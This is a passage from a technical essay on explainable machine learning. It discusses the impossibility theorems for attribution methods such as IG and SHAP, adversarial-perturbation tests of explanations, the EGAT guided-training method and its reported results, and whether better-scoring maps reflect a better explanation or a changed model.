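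- **Sets of options.** The explanation could list every direction that would help. Between nine and eleven years, the applicant would see both, so the new option would appear before the old one disappeared.

If none of these is possible, they would prioritise recourse over robustness, since recourse is the purpose of such an explanation. They add that restricting models enough to guarantee a unique nearest input would usually be impractical.

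Training a smoother model does not remove the conflict. The loan score has a constant second derivative of 2, and multiplying the score and the required gain by 0.001 would make the curvature negligible without changing any of the advice. The conflict depends on the shape of the set of helpful changes, which RAR, the curvature penalties and R2ET do not control.

### One score for opposite behaviours

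IG and SHAP can be uninformative even far from any point where the advice has to change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every complete and linear method. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, as IG's do. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if a feature's score depends only on that feature's own function when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature.

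For a model with a single feature, completeness alone determines the score, whatever happens between the baseline and the input. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | IG or SHAP score | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x up to ½, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| \|2x − 1\| | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A user cannot tell from a positive score whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. A score of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature either, since the third model is the most sensitive of the three at the input.

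Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the input, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's chances of being right in the two cases, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin instead of using the attribution would score ½ on both, which is the best trade-off the theorem allows. The proof generalises the table. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, some model has both, because it can bend further away from the input to produce that score. This assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the class of models is rich enough to contain such bends, as ReLU networks of moderate size are.

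These are worst-case results, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature, usually within 10% of the feature's range on either side. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was about as good as guessing on images.

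The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always answers the sensitivity question correctly if the neighbourhood is small enough. They also show that someone who can query the model may not need an attribution. If the model's output changes no faster than its input, a test of whether any of ten pixels matters would need about 20,000 queries to detect a real effect over 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this test suits a suspected watermark better than a whole image.

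The theorem also holds for models that must satisfy a Lipschitz condition, so robust training that limits how fast the output can change does not make IG or SHAP informative. The theorem doesn't prevent IG maps from being stable, so a defender may succeed in stabilising scores that give the user no information about the effect of changing a feature.

A limit on curvature is different, because the proof relies on models that curve. A feature's IG score divided by its distance from the baseline is the average slope along the path. If the gradient can change by at most H* per unit of distance, the slope at the input differs from this average by at most H*/2 times the length of the path. In the table above, a score of 1 would guarantee a rising output if H* were below 2. But a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image is about 28 units from a black baseline, so even with an H* of 1, the slope could differ from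 the average by 14. The limit would also have to hold along the whole path, whereas the penalties reduce curvature only at or near the training images.

### Attacking the features that an explanation names

Bilodeau and colleagues advise researchers to define the task first, then test for it directly. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues use adversarial attacks for such a test in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020).

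The usual way to test an attribution is to remove the highest-scored features and see how much the output changes. In an image, removal often means painting pixels black. This hardly changes a pixel that was already dark, so the test favours explanations that highlight bright pixels and may penalise a correct one that highlights a black dog. Hsieh and colleagues make small perturbations instead. For a set S of features, they define

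ε*(S) = the length of the smallest δ that changes the prediction, where δ is zero outside S

If an explanation identifies the right features, a small change to them should be enough to change the prediction, so their ε* should be low. With those features held fixed, only a large change to the remaining features should change the prediction, so ε* for the remaining features should be high.

Suppose a classifier answers "yes" if 2x₁ + x₂ is above 1, and the input is (1, 1). To change the answer, an attacker would have to lower x₁ by 1 or x₂ by 2. If an explanation names x₁, ε* is 1 for the named feature and 2 for the other. If it names x₂ instead, these values are the wrong way round. For an attribution that scores every feature, Hsieh and colleagues repeat the test with the top feature, the top two and so on, and summarise the results by the area under the curve.

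The test can also expose redundancy. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when max(x₁, x₂) exceeds 0.5. To change the answer at (1.00, 0.99), an attacker has to lower both features, so only a set containing both has a finite ε*. The gradient there is (1, 0), which is correct about tiny changes in the score but would lead a user to think the decision depends on x₁ alone.

A constant map would usually fail this test. If a network's map always highlighted the top left corner, attacking the pixels there would rarely be the easiest way to change the prediction. Such a measure would therefore be a useful addition to the stability scores in most experiments on robust training.

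Finding the exact size of the smallest perturbation, ε*, is intractable for a modern network, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent, which can overestimate ε* but not underestimate it. A weak attack could therefore make irrelevant features and relevant ones look equally hard to exploit. The scores are also hard to compare between networks, because adversarial training is meant to increase ε* for every set of features. They are best used to compare explanations of the same network.

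### Guiding the map to the right region

Another response is to train the network so that its maps highlight the features that ought to matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, start from the observation that a very stable map can still point to a misleading region. (This is Chao Chen, not the Jiefeng Chen of RAR.) Their method, EGAT, combines adversarial training with a guide, M, which shows where the map should be high. For an image x and an attacked copy x̃, the loss is

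L(x) + 0.5 · [ KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)) + 0.2 · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x̃)‖ ] + BCE(Φ(x), M(x)) + R

Here Φ is the Grad-CAM map. The terms in square brackets keep the prediction and the map stable under attack. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, penalises differences between the map and the guide. R discourages large maps and makes the network behave consistently on blends of two images from the same class.

People would normally make the guide by outlining the relevant object in every training image, which takes a lot of work. EGAT avoids this by using a greyscale copy of the image as the guide. The stated justification is that contrast and brightness often correlate with what an image shows. But this guide marks bright pixels as important and dark ones as unimportant, so it would direct the map away from a black dog on a pale floor. EGAT's training therefore includes the same bias that Hsieh and colleagues wanted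 to remove from tests of explanations.

Chen and colleagues tested EGAT with a ResNet-50 on eight sets of photographs, four from the VLCS collection and four from wildlife cameras. They measured faithfulness in two ways. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the correct class falls when they remove the highest-scored region, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when they keep only that region, so lower is better. The table shows the results of ordinary training, then those of EGAT:

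| Photographs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 98.7% → 99.7% | 38.5% → 98.2% | 0.5 → 9.7 | 38.7 → 1.4 |
| LabelMe | 76.2% → 78.7% | 4.2% → 55.7% | 14.0 → 19.7 | 12.8 → 13.8 |
| SUN09 | 81.3% → 83.6% | 7.0% → 52.2% | 18.6 → 16.4 | 27.2 → 34.2 |
| VOC2007 | 84.9% → 86.7% | 13.0% → 45.2% | 18.5 → 25.7 | 18.8 → 29.6 |
| Camera 38 | 86.0% → 85.2% | 9.8% → 54.5% | 54.9 → 62.8 | 23.6 → 26.3 |
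| Camera 43 | 80.4% → 81.7% | 16.4% → 48.3% | 56.4 → 57.0 | 38.4 → 65.5 |
| Camera 46 | 79.1% → 78.7% | 3.6% → 42.4% | 43.4 → 58.4 | 15.0 → 52.1 |
| Camera 100 | 92.3% → 91.2% | 12.1% → 55.3% | 54.5 → 86.5 | 26.3 → 51.3 |

Robust accuracy improves greatly, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The evidence on explanations is mixed. Comprehensiveness improved on seven of the eight datasets, meaning that removing the highlighted region damaged the prediction more than before. Sufficiency got worse on seven, meaning that the highlighted region alone supported the prediction less well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the maps sometimes highlight parts of the object that are not the most distinctive, such as a cat's paws instead of its face.

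The comparison with other methods includes IG-NORM but not ordinary adversarial training. The closest substitute is a version of EGAT without the guide, which keeps the adversarial terms and R. Adding the guide improved comprehensiveness on four datasets and reduced it on the other four. It improved sufficiency on two and worsened it on six. Chen and colleagues conclude that the guide significantly improves interpretability, citing Camera 46, where comprehensiveness rose from 37.7 to 58.4. But sufficiency on that dataset worsened from 33.1 to 52.1. The robust accuracy comes almost entirely from the other terms, since removing the guide raised it on five datasets and never lowered it by a full point.

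In Chen and colleagues' test on unfamiliar photographs, replacing the greyscale guide with human annotations raised accuracy from 39.0% to 45.4% on SUN09 and from 46.6% to 56.8% on VOC2007. Adding heavy noise to the greyscale guide lowered accuracy on VOC2007 to 41.0%. But keeping the greyscale guide and replacing Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad raised accuracy on SUN09 to 44.5%, nearly as much as the annotations did. The test measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether better guides make the maps more faithful.

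The paper also offers a theoretical reason to want maps that are both stable and in the right place. Suppose two images show the same object on different backgrounds, and the backgrounds are a distance D apart. If the explanation is the input gradient, the change in the prediction is at most

b · D + (κ/2) · D²

where b is the size of the gradient on the background and κ is the explanation's Lipschitz constant. A perfectly stable map has a κ of 0, but if it highlights the background, b can still be large and the prediction can change with the scenery.

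Chen and colleagues claim that EGAT provably reduces this change. The inequality would support that claim only if training had reduced b and κ, and they argue that it did but do not prove it. They also trained on Grad-CAM maps, while the inequality concerns gradients. The inequality is also very loose for large changes. With b = 0.01, κ = 0.1 and D = 10, the limit is 5.1, although a probability cannot change by more than 1.

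### A more faithful explanation or a different model

A network's maps may score better after training because the explanation describes the model more accurately, or because the model has become easier to describe. Suppose the bank replaces max(x₁, x₂) with (x₁ + x₂)/2. The gradient is now (½, ½) for every couple, which is a stable and correct explanation of the new rule. But the bank still has no better explanation of the old rule, and the new one gives a couple with incomes of 1.00 and 0.20 a score of 0.60 instead of 1.00.

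For the couple this may be an improvement, as long as the bank uses the new rule to make its decisions. If the bank kept the old rule but explained it with the gradient of the new one, the explanation would be false. Smoothing a network only for its explanations carries the same risk. A researcher can separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the explanation by changing one at a time. MeTFA does not change the model, so any change in faithfulness must come from the explanation. RAR, CRC and EGAT all retrain the model, so a better score could come from either the model or the explanation.

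The difference matters even more when two models are equally good. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint whose central proof has been checked by computer, argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) all at once. Of the two bank models, one uses only income and the other only house value. A ranking that always puts income first is stable but wrong about the second model. A ranking that follows each model is faithful but changes when the bank retrains. Ranking the two features equally avoids both problems but leaves the ranking incomplete. Robust training can at best choose one of the models and keep its explanations stable.

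Guided training adds the possibility that the map improves while the model does not:

| The model relies on | The map highlights the animal | The map highlights the background |
|---|---|---|
| The animal | Correct and reassuring | Wrong, and a false alarm |
| The background | Wrong, and falsely reassuring | Correct, and a useful warning |

Penalising maps that depart from the guide pushes them into the first column, whatever the model relies on. This is an improvement if the model changes too, but if only the map changes, the fault remains and the map no longer shows it. The maps alone cannot distinguish the two outcomes, so someone has to change the background and check whether the predictions change.

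There is some evidence of this kind for EGAT. Chen and colleagues trained networks on one VLCS dataset and tested them on another, where the objects appear in different surroundings. Networks trained with EGAT were more accurate than ordinarily trained ones in 11 of the 12 combinations. For example, when trained on SUN09 and tested on LabelMe, they reached 67.7% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for ordinary training. This suggests that the model itself improved. However, Chen and colleagues did not repeat the test without the guide, so the gain may come from the adversarial terms or from blending images.

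*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined guided training in a controlled setting with a known shortcut, a feature that predicts the label but isn't the evidence people want the model to use. Training the explanations to match the intended region, or to stay the same when irrelevant details changed, sometimes made gradient explanations more faithful, but more consistently made them plausible. Training the model to predict from the intended region alone could make it more robust to changes in the shortcut and direct it towards the foreground, but make its explanations less faithful. Explanations can also become more faithful while the model still relies on the shortcut.
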